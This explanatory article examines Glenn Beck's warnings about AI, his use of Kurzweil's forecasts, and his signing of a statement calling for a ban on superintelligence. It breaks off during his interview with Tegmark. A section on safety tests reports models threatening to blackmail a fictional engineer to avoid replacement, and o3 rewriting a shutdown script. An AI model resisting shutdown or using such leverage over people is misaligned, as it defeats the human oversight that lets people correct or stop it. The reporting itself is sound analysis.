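# Glenn Beck's warnings about AI, transhumanism and superintelligence

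## Who is Glenn Beck, and how did he first present the singularity?

Glenn Beck is an American conservative broadcaster who has hosted a national talk-radio show since the early 2000s. He moved into television at CNN Headline News, where his program premiered on May 8, 2006, according to Morlino's *On his CNN debut, Beck misrepresented study, mocked guest, made suggestive remarks* (2006). He left in 2008, hosted a show on Fox News from 2009 to 2011, and then built his own outlet, TheBlaze, now part of Blaze Media. Press and Appearances' *Two interviews on future possibilities* (2025) lists the radio host Mark Levin as his co-founder. In October 2025 Beck signed the Statement on Superintelligence, a call to prohibit AI that far outperforms humans until scientists agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. A 2012 book under his name had said that such machines were coming and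 that people who resisted would get run over.

### Kurzweil's forecast

Beck took much of his picture of the future from Ray Kurzweil, who invented scanners, music synthesizers and reading machines for the blind but became better known for his predictions. Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a coming period in which technology changes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. He dates it to 2045. He said in WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain* that the combined intelligence of people and machines will have grown a billionfold by then, which he thinks is a large enough change to deserve the name.

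Kurzweil bases the date on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) presents it as a law about information technology, under which measures such as the amount of computing a dollar buys grow exponentially, unaffected by wars and recessions. A quantity that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in ten years and about 1,000-fold in twenty. He explains this growth by saying that engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. Any single technique eventually reaches its limit, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s when engineers could no longer shrink them, but in his account the slowdown pushes people to find a successor, and transistors and then integrated circuits continued the same exponential growth. He traces the trend in computing back to the US census of 1890.

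The successor is the doubtful part, since nothing guarantees that one will arrive on time. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu objects that Kurzweil looks at the shape of a curve and ignores what produces it. Luu recalls that when Kurzweil was forecasting ever faster growth in computer performance, chip engineers already expected that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the old gains in speed. Luu also found that Kurzweil rounded up in 2001, when he put the yearly gain in life expectancy at almost half a year. The worldwide figure was 0.3 years and the American one 0.2.

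The singularity is often discussed alongside the terms "intelligence explosion" and "transhumanism". In an intelligence explosion, an AI that is good at designing AI improves itself repeatedly and soon far surpasses humans. Transhumanism is the view that humans can and should use technology to surpass their biological limits, including by merging with machines. A person can expect an intelligence explosion and still reject transhumanism, but Beck's programs tended to treat these ideas as one. TheBlaze's *How Are Advancing Tech, the 'Singularity' and Gov't Regulation All Connected?* (2013), a staff write-up of one of his shows, first describes the singularity as the point at which people and technology become indistinguishable, and a few paragraphs later as the point at which machines surpass people in intelligence.

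Beck interviewed Kurzweil on CNN Headline News on May 30, 2008, and told viewers he had been trying to get him on for ten years. They spent much of the hour on near-term subjects, including health, fossil fuels and the joining of technology to the body, and Kurzweil showed a phone that read printed pages aloud. Kurzweil also applied his method to energy, saying that solar power was doubling every two years and was seven doublings from being the world's dominant source. At that pace, the seventh doubling would have come in 2022, when solar still supplied only a small share of the world's energy.

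### "Adapt or Die"

The fullest early statement of the idea under Beck's name is "Adapt or Die: The Coming Intelligence Explosion", the last chapter of his June 2012 book *Cowards*. A post on LessWrong, a forum whose members had discussed the risks of advanced AI for years, reproduced the text under the title *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI researchers*. Many readers there could not believe it. One pointed out that Beck openly says his books are ghost-written, and guessed that someone else had read the technical papers in the notes. Another linked to an older montage about AI from Beck's radio show and found it much less friendly to the singularity. Nobody established who wrote the chapter, so it is good evidence of what Beck was willing to publish as his own view in 2012, but not of what he had read or worked out for himself.

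Whoever wrote the piece starts with a time traveler who shows an iPhone to scientists in the England of 1678. They take it for magic, and they would have found the end of smallpox or a moon landing just as absurd. The writer concludes that people underestimate the future because they judge it by the past. The writer then uses compound interest to explain exponential growth, and says the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress, measured at today's rate. Kurzweil's timetable follows. Kurzweil expected translation tools and house-cleaning robots to be common in the 2010s, tiny robots to repair the body from inside in the 2020s, and people to be able to copy their minds onto machines by the 2030s.

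The writer finds Kurzweil's definition of the singularity rather vague and prefers the older notion of an intelligence explosion. In that scenario, people build an AI that is better than they are at designing AI. The AI then improves itself, and each improvement makes it better at making the next one, until it is smarter than all humans put together and as far ahead of them in science, politics and social skill as a calculator is in arithmetic.

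The writer cites forecasts in support. Justin Rattner, then Intel's chief technology officer, expected some kind of singularity by 2048, and the AI researcher Richard Sutton expected an intelligence explosion near the middle of the century. The philosopher David Chalmers gave it a 50 percent chance by 2100, and participants at a 2009 conference on AI tended to give it the same chance by 2045. These forecasts are opinions about timing and give little support to the third step, on which the argument depends. If each round of improvement is harder to find than the last, a self-improving machine could slow down instead of exploding, a possibility the writer passes over with "well, you get the point".

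The warning appears in a sidebar. The writer argues that once machines are smarter than people, people will be no more able to negotiate with them than chimpanzees are with us, and that every kind of AI that people then knew how to build "definitely would not want the same things we do". A safe design would need new techniques for making sense of human preferences and a more flexible decision theory, a mathematical account of how an agent should choose between actions. The writer names two groups working on this, the Future of Humanity Institute in Britain and the Singularity Institute in America, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and complains that humanity spends more on lipstick research than on this work.

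The chapter's notes include six papers and essays by researchers associated with the Singularity Institute. Luke Muehlhauser wrote "So You Want to Save the World" alone, "The Singularity and Machine Ethics" with Louie Helm, and "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" with Anna Salamon. The other three are "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and a Negative Factor in Global Risk" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, "The Benefits of a Successful Singularity" by Michael Anissimov, and "Learning What to Value" by Daniel Dewey.

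Most of the chapter is far more optimistic than the sidebar. Self-improving machines would easily cure cancer and develop clean energy. People could live in a different virtual world every day, or explore the galaxy with backup copies of their minds safe at home. Humanity might even end suffering and death.

The writer then turns to politics. Record shops, newspapers and booksellers have already lost out to new technology, and the writer thinks powerful people in business and government can see that they are next. They try to slow progress by making the public dependent on government and by limiting personal freedom. The writer expects them to fail, because the explosion is coming "so long as science itself continues", and thinks they will only leave the country unprepared for it. To show what is at stake, the writer cites the economist Robin Hanson, who estimated that the world economy,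 which now doubles in about 15 years, would double every week to month after the singularity. (At one doubling a month, it would be some 4,000 times larger after a year.) The writer warns that "the machines won't be the problem; humans will be", because a farmer who ignores the machine's advice or a Food and Drug Administration that refuses its cure could spoil these gains.

That line is hard to reconcile with the sidebar. If every known design produces a machine with the wrong goals, then the machines are a problem, and an official who delays them may be helping everyone. A shift in the meaning of "prepare" obscures this conflict. In the sidebar, it means solving a research problem before the AI arrives, but by the end it means being ready to change how one works five or fifty times in a life. The writer also never considers a law against building one kind of system while the rest of science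 continues, which is roughly what Beck endorsed in 2025.

### The 78 percent figure

To show that Kurzweil is credible, the writer reports that of the 147 predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, 78 percent were entirely correct and another 8 percent roughly so. The writer does not say that Kurzweil scored the predictions himself, in the 2010 essay, and he marked generously. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and he counted this as correct because people carry devices in their pockets and clip iPods to their blouses. The chapter's one worked example is his prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards. A critic had marked it false, but Kurzweil defended it by counting cameras and music players as portable computers. The number of predictions he assessed also changed. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's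 Slippery Futurism* cites an earlier self-assessment that covers 108 predictions from the same book, with 89 "entirely correct".

Others have judged the same book more harshly. In March 2012, about three months before *Cowards* appeared, Alex Knapp of Forbes reviewed the predictions for 2009 and found most of them wrong, The New Atlantis reported. One wrong prediction was that the economy would keep expanding in 2009, a year of deep recession. In a reply that 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012) carried the next day, Kurzweil called Knapp's headline "blatantly inaccurate". By then *Cowards* may have been too far into production for the dispute to affect it.

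The most careful count came the following January, when Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the book into 172 predictions and had nine volunteers rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group of volunteers worked through the same predictions on another website. Luu later checked a different set, taken from a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited as proof of his accuracy.

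| Scorer | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, of himself | 147 for 2009 | 78% entirely, 8% essentially | 2%, with 12% partly right |
| Armstrong, nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true | 46% |
| Armstrong, second group | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Luu | Wikipedia list | 7% | no separate figure |

Armstrong's two results bear directly on the figure in *Cowards*, unlike Luu's 7 percent, which came from a different list. They put the share of correct predictions at well under half. Some of the gap between that and 78 percent comes from predictions worded so loosely that a friendly reader and a strict one can sincerely disagree about whether they came true. Armstrong still thought the record respectable, since specific claims about the world ten years ahead are easy to get wrong, and in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* again called the result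 pretty good for forecasts of that range. It is hard to say how good without rival forecasts from 1999 to compare. One reader who skimmed the 2019 predictions in 2020 thought Kurzweil had done much better on software than on hardware or biology. If that is right, it helps the chapter's case a little, since an intelligence explosion would be largely a matter of software.

### Second thoughts on the air

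Five months after the book, on November 20, 2012, Beck interviewed Kurzweil again, this time for about half an hour on his own channel. He was still impressed, saying that the two met every five years or so and that each time more of the predictions seemed to be coming true, according to TheBlaze's *Ridiculously Accurate 'Futurist' Shares His Bold Prediction on The Glenn Beck Program* (2012). But he also expressed an unease that is absent from "Adapt or Die". Danaylov (2012), in *Glenn Beck Interviews Ray Kurzweil*, recorded three of his remarks. Beck said that he used Yahoo, although it often failed to find what he wanted, because "I am helping you create artificial intelligence if I use Google". He asked what separated Kurzweil from someone who had worked in the eugenics program of the 1930s. He also told Kurzweil that he was "both celebrating" and despising him, torn because he did not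 know how it would end.

Danaylov doesn't admire Beck and picked these lines because they made him laugh, so they are abridged and leave out Kurzweil's answers. Still, they are Beck's own words, and nobody can be sure that the chapter is. The eugenics question is also serious, because eugenicists too meant to improve humanity through applied science. Transhumanists usually reply that eugenics programs coerced people, while enhancement would be voluntary. That reply holds only if people who decline enhancement can still get jobs.

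Some LessWrong readers suspected another motive. One wrote that Beck had a creationist agenda and had found a way to support it with the singularity, and another that he had said as much in an interview with Kurzweil. The available evidence doesn't establish this. Neither reader quoted Beck, and nothing of the kind appears in Danaylov's extracts, TheBlaze's account of the 2012 conversation, or the notice on Beck's own site, *Glenn sits down with renowned futurist Ray Kurzweil*. The sidebar in *Cowards* is headed "Intelligent Design?", but this refers to the design of AI systems.

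On January 17, 2013, Beck devoted a whole program to the subject. He asked viewers to picture a time 35 years away when brains would connect directly to the internet, and described the moment when AI would begin to design things itself. He repeated the book's claim that nobody can stop these changes. "The answer is not, should not and cannot be regulation," he said, because technology would move so quickly that any rule would be out of date before it passed. His example was a plastic gun magazine that people could print at home. Politicians were proposing to ban high-capacity magazines, but his guest Cody Wilson, whose group had posted the design, said people had downloaded it more than 50,000 times in a week.

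Beck instead called for moral self-government, saying that people had to "tame ourselves" and know their "why". In another passage, preserved in Press and Appearances' *What happens when machine overtakes man?* (2013), he said that there was "nothing to fear as long as we are in control", and called for strength in ethics, community and decency. He compared technology to fire, which is useful to people who master it and dangerous to people who lose control of it. The comparison suits a 3D printer, which a decent owner will use to make decent things, but it suits self-improving AI much less well. Fire has no aims and cannot redesign itself, and the public's good character does little to restrain the few companies that build such AI.

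Three weeks later Beck invited David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, to talk about transhumanism. Gelernter distinguished between joining machines to the body and joining them to the mind. He thought the first would improve human life by making people stronger and letting them live longer. The second, he thought, would change thought itself, and people would lose what makes them human. *Cowards*, by contrast, presents backup copies of the mind as an attraction. The two kinds of merger are also hard to separate in practice. The brain connections Beck had described in January would benefit the body through the mind, by sharpening sight and hearing and letting people repair a limb by picturing it.

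Gelernter's second complaint, according to *Expert explains the ethical dangers of using technology to alter human nature* (2013) on Beck's site, was that most scientists had until recently seen their work through the lens of faith but now treated science as its own justification. He called the new outlook "aggressive science worshipping". The write-up gives no evidence for such a broad claim about scientists' beliefs. Beck's version of the complaint was more political. In TheBlaze's *'Transhumanist Movement' Is Coming* (2013), he asked what would be left of the Declaration of Independence's phrase about rights endowed by a creator if people lost the concept of the soul and became creators themselves. He still thought the future was bright "if we go in with open eyes".

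A year later, on February 24, 2014, Beck raised the same worry with Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, and its director of ideas, Jared Cohen, during an hour on his program. Kurzweil was by then a director of engineering at the company. TheBlaze's *Glenn Beck Has a Fascinating Talk With the Google Guys* (2014) mentions that Beck wrote his notes by hand as a precaution. He asked whether Google under worse leaders could turn against the American people or grow more powerful than governments. Schmidt replied that the staff would never go along "without a huge riot inside the company". Beck also asked whether they believed in the Constitution and would refuse to hand users' information to the government. Schmidt said that Google strongly favored the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and had changed its systems after learning that the National Security Agency had obtained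 traffic between its data centers.

On AI, Schmidt suggested that consciousness is unique to humans. Beck asked whether a robot made conscious would then count as alive. "Maybe, maybe not," said Schmidt, who added that neither philosophers nor scientists could explain consciousness and that such a machine was many years away. Beck replied, "2030, according to the guy who works for you." Kurzweil's published forecast was that machines would match human intelligence by 2029, and Beck conflated that with consciousness. Schmidt called himself more pessimistic about the timing and promised that meetings, tests and product reviews would come before any such release. Beck wanted people to settle what counts as life before the machines arrived, and he sighed that he had hoped for a more philosophical conversation. Schmidt said that computers should serve humans "and not the other way around", and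 that he expected society as a whole to make those decisions, not just Google or other technology companies.

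## What does Beck now warn that AI will do?

In June 2014, four months after Schmidt told Beck that society as a whole would decide how far AI should go, Elon Musk warned on CNBC that AI could have dangerous outcomes. Beck discussed the warning on his radio show and stressed that Musk thought a "Terminator-like scenario" was feasible, according to *Tesla CEO Elon Musk fears the potential dangerous outcomes of artificial intelligence* (2014) on Beck's site. Musk has been one of his main authorities ever since. In The Glenn Beck Program's *80 percent of our stock market fate* (2018), Beck still expected AI to be either terrifying or awesome and admitted that he did not know which. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he mostly argued that it would be terrifying.

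Beck warns about loss of control, surveillance, dependence on technology companies, unemployment, engineers who want to build a god, and pressure to merge with machines. Some of these dangers come from AI that does whatever a dictator tells it, and others from AI that nobody can control. Blaze Media's staff write up most of the broadcasts in which he gives these warnings and mix their own sentences with his, so only the words they put in quotation marks are certainly Beck's.

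### Machines that nobody controls

In July 2017 Beck said in Blaze Media's *Glenn* (2017) that AI "will not think like us", and he asked how a society that no longer agrees on right and wrong could teach a machine the difference. Blaze Media (2017) reported that in September he described the aim of the international AI race as a superintelligence with "no human morality", although he also wanted America to stay ahead in that race. He urged his audience to read James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, and said in Blaze Media's *Listen* that AI "may mean the end of humans".

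By April 2023, Beck was describing how an AI might come to kill all humans. It could misinterpret an instruction to protect the planet, he suggested in Blaze Media's *Artificial intelligence is learning at an ALARMING rate* (2023). The example is crude, since today's chatbots understand that a person who asks them to protect the planet does not want everyone dead. The harder problem is whether a system that understands what people want will also be motivated to do it, which is closer to the subject of the sidebar in *Cowards*.

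Two years later he added that people may be unable to switch a system off even when they want to. Schmidt, by then Google's former chief executive, had said that people should unplug AIs at once if they start talking to each other in a language nobody understands. Beck agreed, but in The Glenn Beck Program's *Evidence AI is REBELLING against its creators*, from late May 2025, he asked what happens if the data center is "running defense systems, or the stock market". This is his best argument about control because it doesn't assume that AI will rebel. Once a country depends on a system, switching it off does serious harm, so whoever has to decide will hesitate.

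He has since become more absolute. He told the BlazeTV host Allie Beth Stuckey in Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck* (2026) that "everything we would do is a baby gate," meaning that nobody will ever control a superintelligence. The image is vivid but isn't an argument for that conclusion.

Several of his guests have given him better material. Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist and co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, appeared on Beck's television show in 2023. He argued that everyone will lose unless all the major developers slow down soon, according to the episode description that AIPressRoom's *Apocalypse GPT* reposted. In 2025 Beck drew on the physicist Max Tegmark, who wants to prohibit superintelligence.

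Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, had the most direct knowledge. In Blaze Media's *‘Permanent dystopia’* (2025), he told Beck that the heads of the AI companies openly intend to build superintelligence, and that many early employees knew it "could literally kill everyone". He said he left OpenAI because it had promised a large research effort on controlling AIs smarter than people, and he saw little of it. His account supports Beck's claim that the race is reckless, but not the baby gate comparison, since someone who resigns over neglected research presumably thinks the research might work.

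Beck was much calmer on February 2, 2026. AI agents had been posting to one another on a site called Moltbook, and some had begun to write about freedom and autonomy, which many people took for an awakening. Beck explained in The Glenn Beck Program's *Best of the Program* (2026) that language models repeat phrases from the human writing they learn from, which is full of revolutions, civil rights movements and science fiction. "Don't mistake output for agency," he said. He thought the nearer danger was "delegation without wisdom". He expected people tired of passwords and small decisions to let an agent handle ten minor jobs, see that it does them well, and then hand over something bigger. As an example, he said that he had once warned listeners against Face ID and then adopted it because he was sick of typing passwords.

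### The blackmail and shutdown tests

Blaze Media's *18 months to dystopia* (2025), a write-up of Beck's program from that December, claims that AI is already blackmailing engineers in safety tests and refusing commands to shut down. Both claims have a real basis, but researchers staged the situations. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that one of its models had threatened to reveal damaging information about an engineer to avoid being replaced. The company had invented the engineer and the information, and had left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. A month later, Anthropic reported similar behavior in other developers' models under similar pressure, and said it knew of no such case in real use. It has since seen much less of this behavior in its newer models. Those models are also more likely to identify a situation as a possible test, which makes their good behavior harder to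 interpret.

The shutdown result came from Palisade Research, a safety group. It gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of math problems, with a shutdown instruction after the third, and o3 sometimes rewrote the shutdown script so it could continue. Beck read out a newspaper report of the test in May 2025 and concluded that "our creation may do the same to us" as people have done to God. When he returned to the story on The Glenn Beck Program nine months later, he said that the model had been told to prepare for shutdown at midnight and that it "hid". Neither detail appears in the report he had read out. The test shows that a model can interfere with its own shutdown, but not why it does so. Training that rewards finished tasks could lead a model to treat a shutdown as an obstacle, even if it has no wish to survive. Such a model could still be dangerous, and it would fit Beck's February argument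 better than his talk of rebellion.

### Surveillance, serfs and lost jobs

Beck warns that AI could enable tyranny even without superintelligence. He told Stuckey in May 2026 that today's technology would have been "horrendous" in Hitler's hands, and that if America goes dark it will "make the Germans look like rookies". In an undated conversation with the host Dave Rubin, which Blaze Media wrote up, he said a government could now weed out unwanted genes and quickly round people up and sort them into categories. He had reacted similarly when Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison proposed that governments gather citizens' health records and genomes to improve public health. Blaze Media's *Elon Musk’s AI 'singularity' WARNING explained* quotes him describing this as putting everything down to "your DNA" into a "giant machine".

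The argument is plausible, because secret police used to need large staffs to read files and follow people, and software can do much of that work cheaply. Beck weakens it when he claims more. In Blaze Media's *Bernie Sanders drops radical new AI plan* (2026), he objected to a bill that would give the government half ownership of the biggest AI companies. He argued in part that developers had spent years using Google data to "map" human brains and were moving toward "the death of free will". The write-up offers no evidence for that claim, and his objection didn't need it, since a government with board seats at companies that hold everyone's messages would be worrying enough.

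Beck agreed with Senator Sanders on one point, that developers built their systems "on your back". He says he first made a similar argument to Kurzweil in 2011. In his example, someone uses Google to research a rival to Google. The company's AI tracks each keystroke, infers the plan, finishes the work sooner and passes it to a parent company that has the money and the distribution. "And so you become a serf," he said in another undated write-up by Blaze Media, with the lord of the manor taking the idea. Large companies copied smaller rivals long before AI, but Beck adds that the copying could start before the rival exists. He doesn't show that any company does this, and a company caught doing it would risk lawsuits and lose customers. Still, people who type their business plans into a chatbot are trusting the company's promises.

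Job loss has been a steady theme for Beck since at least May 2017, when he interviewed the historian Yuval Noah Harari. *Will the Next Big Revolution Create a Worthless Class of Humans?* (2017) lists among their topics a class of people whom economies and armies would no longer need. In January 2018 he asked the novelist William Hertling whether people would be able to opt out of AI. Blaze Media's *Listen* (2018) includes the question but not the answer. In his 2023 book *Dark Future*, Beck predicted that AI would push workers out of jobs at a rapidly increasing rate over the next decade, and that office workers might suffer more than manual ones. His evidence included a 2018 contest in which software found the legal problems in five nondisclosure agreements with 94 percent accuracy, against 85 percent for twenty corporate lawyers. The contest tested only one of the many tasks in a lawyer's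 job, so it is little evidence of how many lawyers a firm will dismiss.

He was less careful on air in November 2023, when he said in The Glenn Beck Program's *The MAJOR CRISIS hidden within OpenAI's Sam Altman drama* that AI would lead to 300 million layoffs. The number matches a Goldman Sachs estimate from that March that AI could automate work equivalent to 300 million full-time jobs. The bank expected many of the affected workers to keep their jobs and do them with AI's help.

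### Gods, elites and the merger with machines

Beck's religious objections are partly about the people who build AI. He told Rubin that they "feel like they're making a god" and are so eager to be in the presence of omnipotence that they expect to come out safely. In May 2026 he said much the same about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Kokotajlo's testimony confirms that these AI companies want to build something far more capable than people, but the religious motive is Beck's interpretation.

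He sees idolatry among users too. In the April 2023 broadcast he compared people scrolling on their phones, heads bowed, to people at prayer. In Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck* (2024), he was "convinced" that a massive solar flare might be God freeing people from "the electronic overseer". In May 2025 he called AI "the tower of Babel in reverse", because this time the builders would be machines that scatter their own languages until humans cannot follow. He also said that no machine can love, repent or stand at the foot of a cross. The speculation about the Antichrist in the Stuckey write-up comes from the staff's introduction, not from Beck.

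Beck also warns about people who would use AI to gain political power. The publisher's summary of *Dark Future*, which Beck wrote with Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute, accuses supporters of the World Economic Forum of seeking to use AI, automation and other technologies to seize control of Western economies and societies. The Forum holds the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders. Beck later described the danger as a "technocratic hellscape" of AI, government digital currencies and tracking devices, "all of which are being designed by Davos elites as we speak", as quoted in The Federalist's *Saving America from the Propaganda Industrial Complex* (2024).

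The book's published excerpt on AI is surprisingly mild. It draws on IBM, Forbes and McKinsey, explains how AI improves supply chains, and grants that it raises the quality of life for most people. Capital Research Center's *Book Profile* found the discussion of AI useful, but thought that readers who already knew the subject would find much of it familiar. The Davos theory is also hard to reconcile with what Kokotajlo told Beck. In his account, companies were racing each other, and nobody at Davos was directing them.

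Beck's distrust of elites extends to programmers. In November 2023 he said "Don't fear the machine" but fear the people who code it, a warning he dated to eight or nine years earlier. His evidence was an OpenAI system's evasive answer when asked whether to utter a racial slur if that would save a billion white people. He went on to imagine an AI that rations medicine and sends it to diverse big cities instead of the middle of the country, which he called "maybe not probable, but possible". The worry about hidden bias is reasonable, though one odd answer is thin support for it. But the idea that programmers can make a machine carry out their politics conflicts with his baby gate warning, which assumes that nobody can make a superintelligence do anything. Beck could hold both views by applying the first to today's AI and the second to a later kind, and he sometimes talks as though he does.

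Beck's sequence ends with people having to merge with machines or be left behind after the singularity, according to the December 2025 write-up. Beck pointed to Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, and asked of a person with its chip, "Are you now AI, or are you a person?" The first patients were paralyzed people who used the implant to control a computer by thought, which no more made them AI than using a keyboard would. The pressure Beck fears would come later, through competition, if employers began to prefer people with implants.

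### Agents, AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

The same broadcast listed stages of AI, starting with AI agents, followed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), artificial superintelligence (ASI) and the singularity. Agents do not really belong in this sequence, because the other terms describe how capable AI is, whereas an agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks with tools, whether well or badly. In July 2025 Beck's lowest stage was narrow AI, which does one particular kind of task, and he said AI was at that stage. That was already out of date, because chatbots could write code, translate and discuss law, though they could not do everything a person can.

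Beck says AGI is "as smart as man is on any given subject" but also "the best at it". The first part matches the usual definition, AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can, but the second is close to superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as "thousands of times smarter than the average person on every subject", although nobody has a scale for measuring a thousandfold difference. The Statement on Superintelligence sets a lower threshold, that a system significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so an AI could fall under the prohibition long before it met Beck's description.

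His accounts also differ on when AI begins improving itself. In *Cowards*, AI becomes superintelligent by improving itself, while in the December version it begins to redesign itself after it is already superintelligent. The order affects when people would have to act, because a rule that applies only to finished superintelligence would come too late if the dangerous step comes earlier.

Beck's use of "singularity" has changed most. Kurzweil uses the word for an irreversible transformation that he looks forward to. *Glenn sits down with renowned futurist Ray Kurzweil*, published on Beck's site in 2012, described it as the time when people begin to augment their biology and intelligence with technology. Beck's newer usage follows Musk's post that humanity was "on the event horizon of the singularity". Beck correctly explained then that the event horizon is the edge of a black hole, past which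 nothing can turn back. In August 2026, after Altman said that people were in the singularity, Beck said in Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck’s URGENT warning* (2026) that the word itself means "you're past the point of return", and added, "We are there."

In physics the singularity is the center of the black hole, not its edge. More importantly, Kurzweil's irreversible change could be good, unlike falling into a black hole, which nobody survives. Six months earlier Beck had said the singularity was "still a ways away". To explain his change of view, the write-up cites Altman's remark but no measurement or new result, and Altman had called the same event "hugely positive". Beck then gave advice about China and data centers, which makes sense only if people can still influence what happens.

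### How the forecasts have fared

| When Beck said it | Forecast | Falls due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AGI and superintelligence within five years | November 2028 | Open |
| May 2024 | "True slavery" in five years | May 2029 | Open, and hard to test |
| May 2025 | AI improves itself without people in six to twelve months | May 2026 | Partly right |
| July 2025 | Last year before things "get really weird" | July 2026 | Too vague to score |
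| December 2025 | AI agents standard by Christmas 2026 | December 2026 | Right for software work, unclear for households |
| December 2025 | A vastly different world in 18 months | June 2027 | Open |

The July 2025 forecast was a response to Grok 4, a model from Musk's company xAI. In Blaze Media's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025), Beck said that it scored "100% on any test for any field", but the same article gives its score as 16.2 percent on ARC-AGI, a benchmark meant to show how close a system is to general intelligence. Beck also repeated Musk's forecasts that Grok 4 would produce breakthroughs in materials within six months and that new physical laws would follow by 2027. The six months ended in January 2026 with no well-known breakthrough of that kind. When Musk calls Grok terrifying, he is also advertising the power of a product his company sells. The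 article is in the record of a July 16, 2025 House hearing, but members often submit outside articles, so its inclusion doesn't show that anyone had checked it.

Beck deserves some credit for the direction of these forecasts. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, though people still direct it. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* that fears of AI wiping out humanity were surging that September. A listener from 2024 might well call all this weird, but Beck never said what would count as weird, so almost any outcome would have fit his forecast.

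Beck is more specific about AI agents, which he described as assistants that open apps, send emails, spend money and negotiate deals while their owner does nothing. Agents are now routine in programming, where the best can finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. It is much less clear how many ordinary people have given one access to their bank account. In February 2026 he predicted that agents would spread faster than the iPhone. That is easier to achieve than he seemed to think, because Apple sold only about six million of the first model.

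### His message to the young, and his own chatbots

In June 2026 Beck told young Americans not to give in to despair. "The weight is real, but the despair is a sales pitch," he said in Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck to young Americans* (2026). He argued that AI may have all the answers but has "not a single reason to get out of bed", while young people have the reasons even when they lack the answers. This fits his February point that people should keep making their own decisions, but it fits less well with the headline "18 months to dystopia", which his own company had put on his warnings, above an invitation to subscribe, six months before.

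Beck both uses and sells AI. He let ChatGPT write three paragraphs of *Dark Future* in his style, then told readers he had changed only a few words. In October 2025 he announced The Torch, an online library of his historical collection that includes George, a chatbot trained on the works of America's founders, as Deseret News (2025) reported. By early 2026 he was explaining on The Glenn Beck Program how George taught children about school walkouts over immigration enforcement.

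Gizmodo's *Glenn Beck Is Giving American History the Grokipedia Treatment* quotes the promise that George offers "verified, factual, memorized, first source truth". Restricting a chatbot to old documents may reduce its errors, but somebody still has to choose the documents. The New Republic, in a hostile article, pointed out that Beck's include thousands of sermons, because he believes that almost everything in the Declaration of Independence and the Bill of Rights came from the pulpit. Historians dispute how much the founders owed to preachers, so a student who asks George would get answers based on one side's choice of documents. Beck's rule about fearing the coders applies to George too, so users should ask who built it and what its builder believes.

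A second system, Glenn AI, draws on what Beck has said over the past 30 years. In February 2026 it produced a monologue about AI agents while he was writing his own on the same subject, without knowing about the other. He told listeners that both were entirely his words and that he wanted to work out why they were so different.

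## What does Beck want done about superintelligence and AI personhood?

Beck said in 2013 that regulation could not be the answer to the singularity, and his 2012 book had called resistance futile. He has since changed his mind. On October 22, 2025, he signed the Statement on Superintelligence, and two months later he proposed a constitutional amendment to keep AI from ever becoming a legal person.

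### What he signed

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tegmark co-founded, organized the Statement. The Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be developed "safely and controllably". It doesn't name anyone to judge the consensus, measure the buy-in or enforce the prohibition.

The threshold for superintelligence is a little uncertain. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* puts it at "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), now carries a March 2026 date and says "most" instead, a threshold an AI could reach much sooner.

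The signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's AI, along with Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry and the broadcaster Steve Bannon. More than 800 people had signed at launch, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's October newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, reports over 15,000 signatures later that day and almost 65,000 by the time it went out. The total later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

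Dastin reported in *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* that Beck did not immediately respond to Reuters. A few hours after the Statement's release, Beck interviewed Tegmark on his radio show. "This is the end of humanity, if we lose control of our technology," he said in *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*, and he urged listeners to sign the Statement and pass it on. He also told them that they would be slaves to AI if it became "general intelligence or super intelligence". The Statement doesn't cover artificial general intelligence, so it is narrower than Beck's fear would justify.

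### Tegmark's case for stopping

Tegmark began with a 2017 essay by Sam Altman, "The Merge", which predicted that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants and discussed merging with machines. Tegmark asked who had consulted the public about that. "Nobody," said Beck, who then kept asking how anyone could stop superintelligence when China and America were both rushing toward it.

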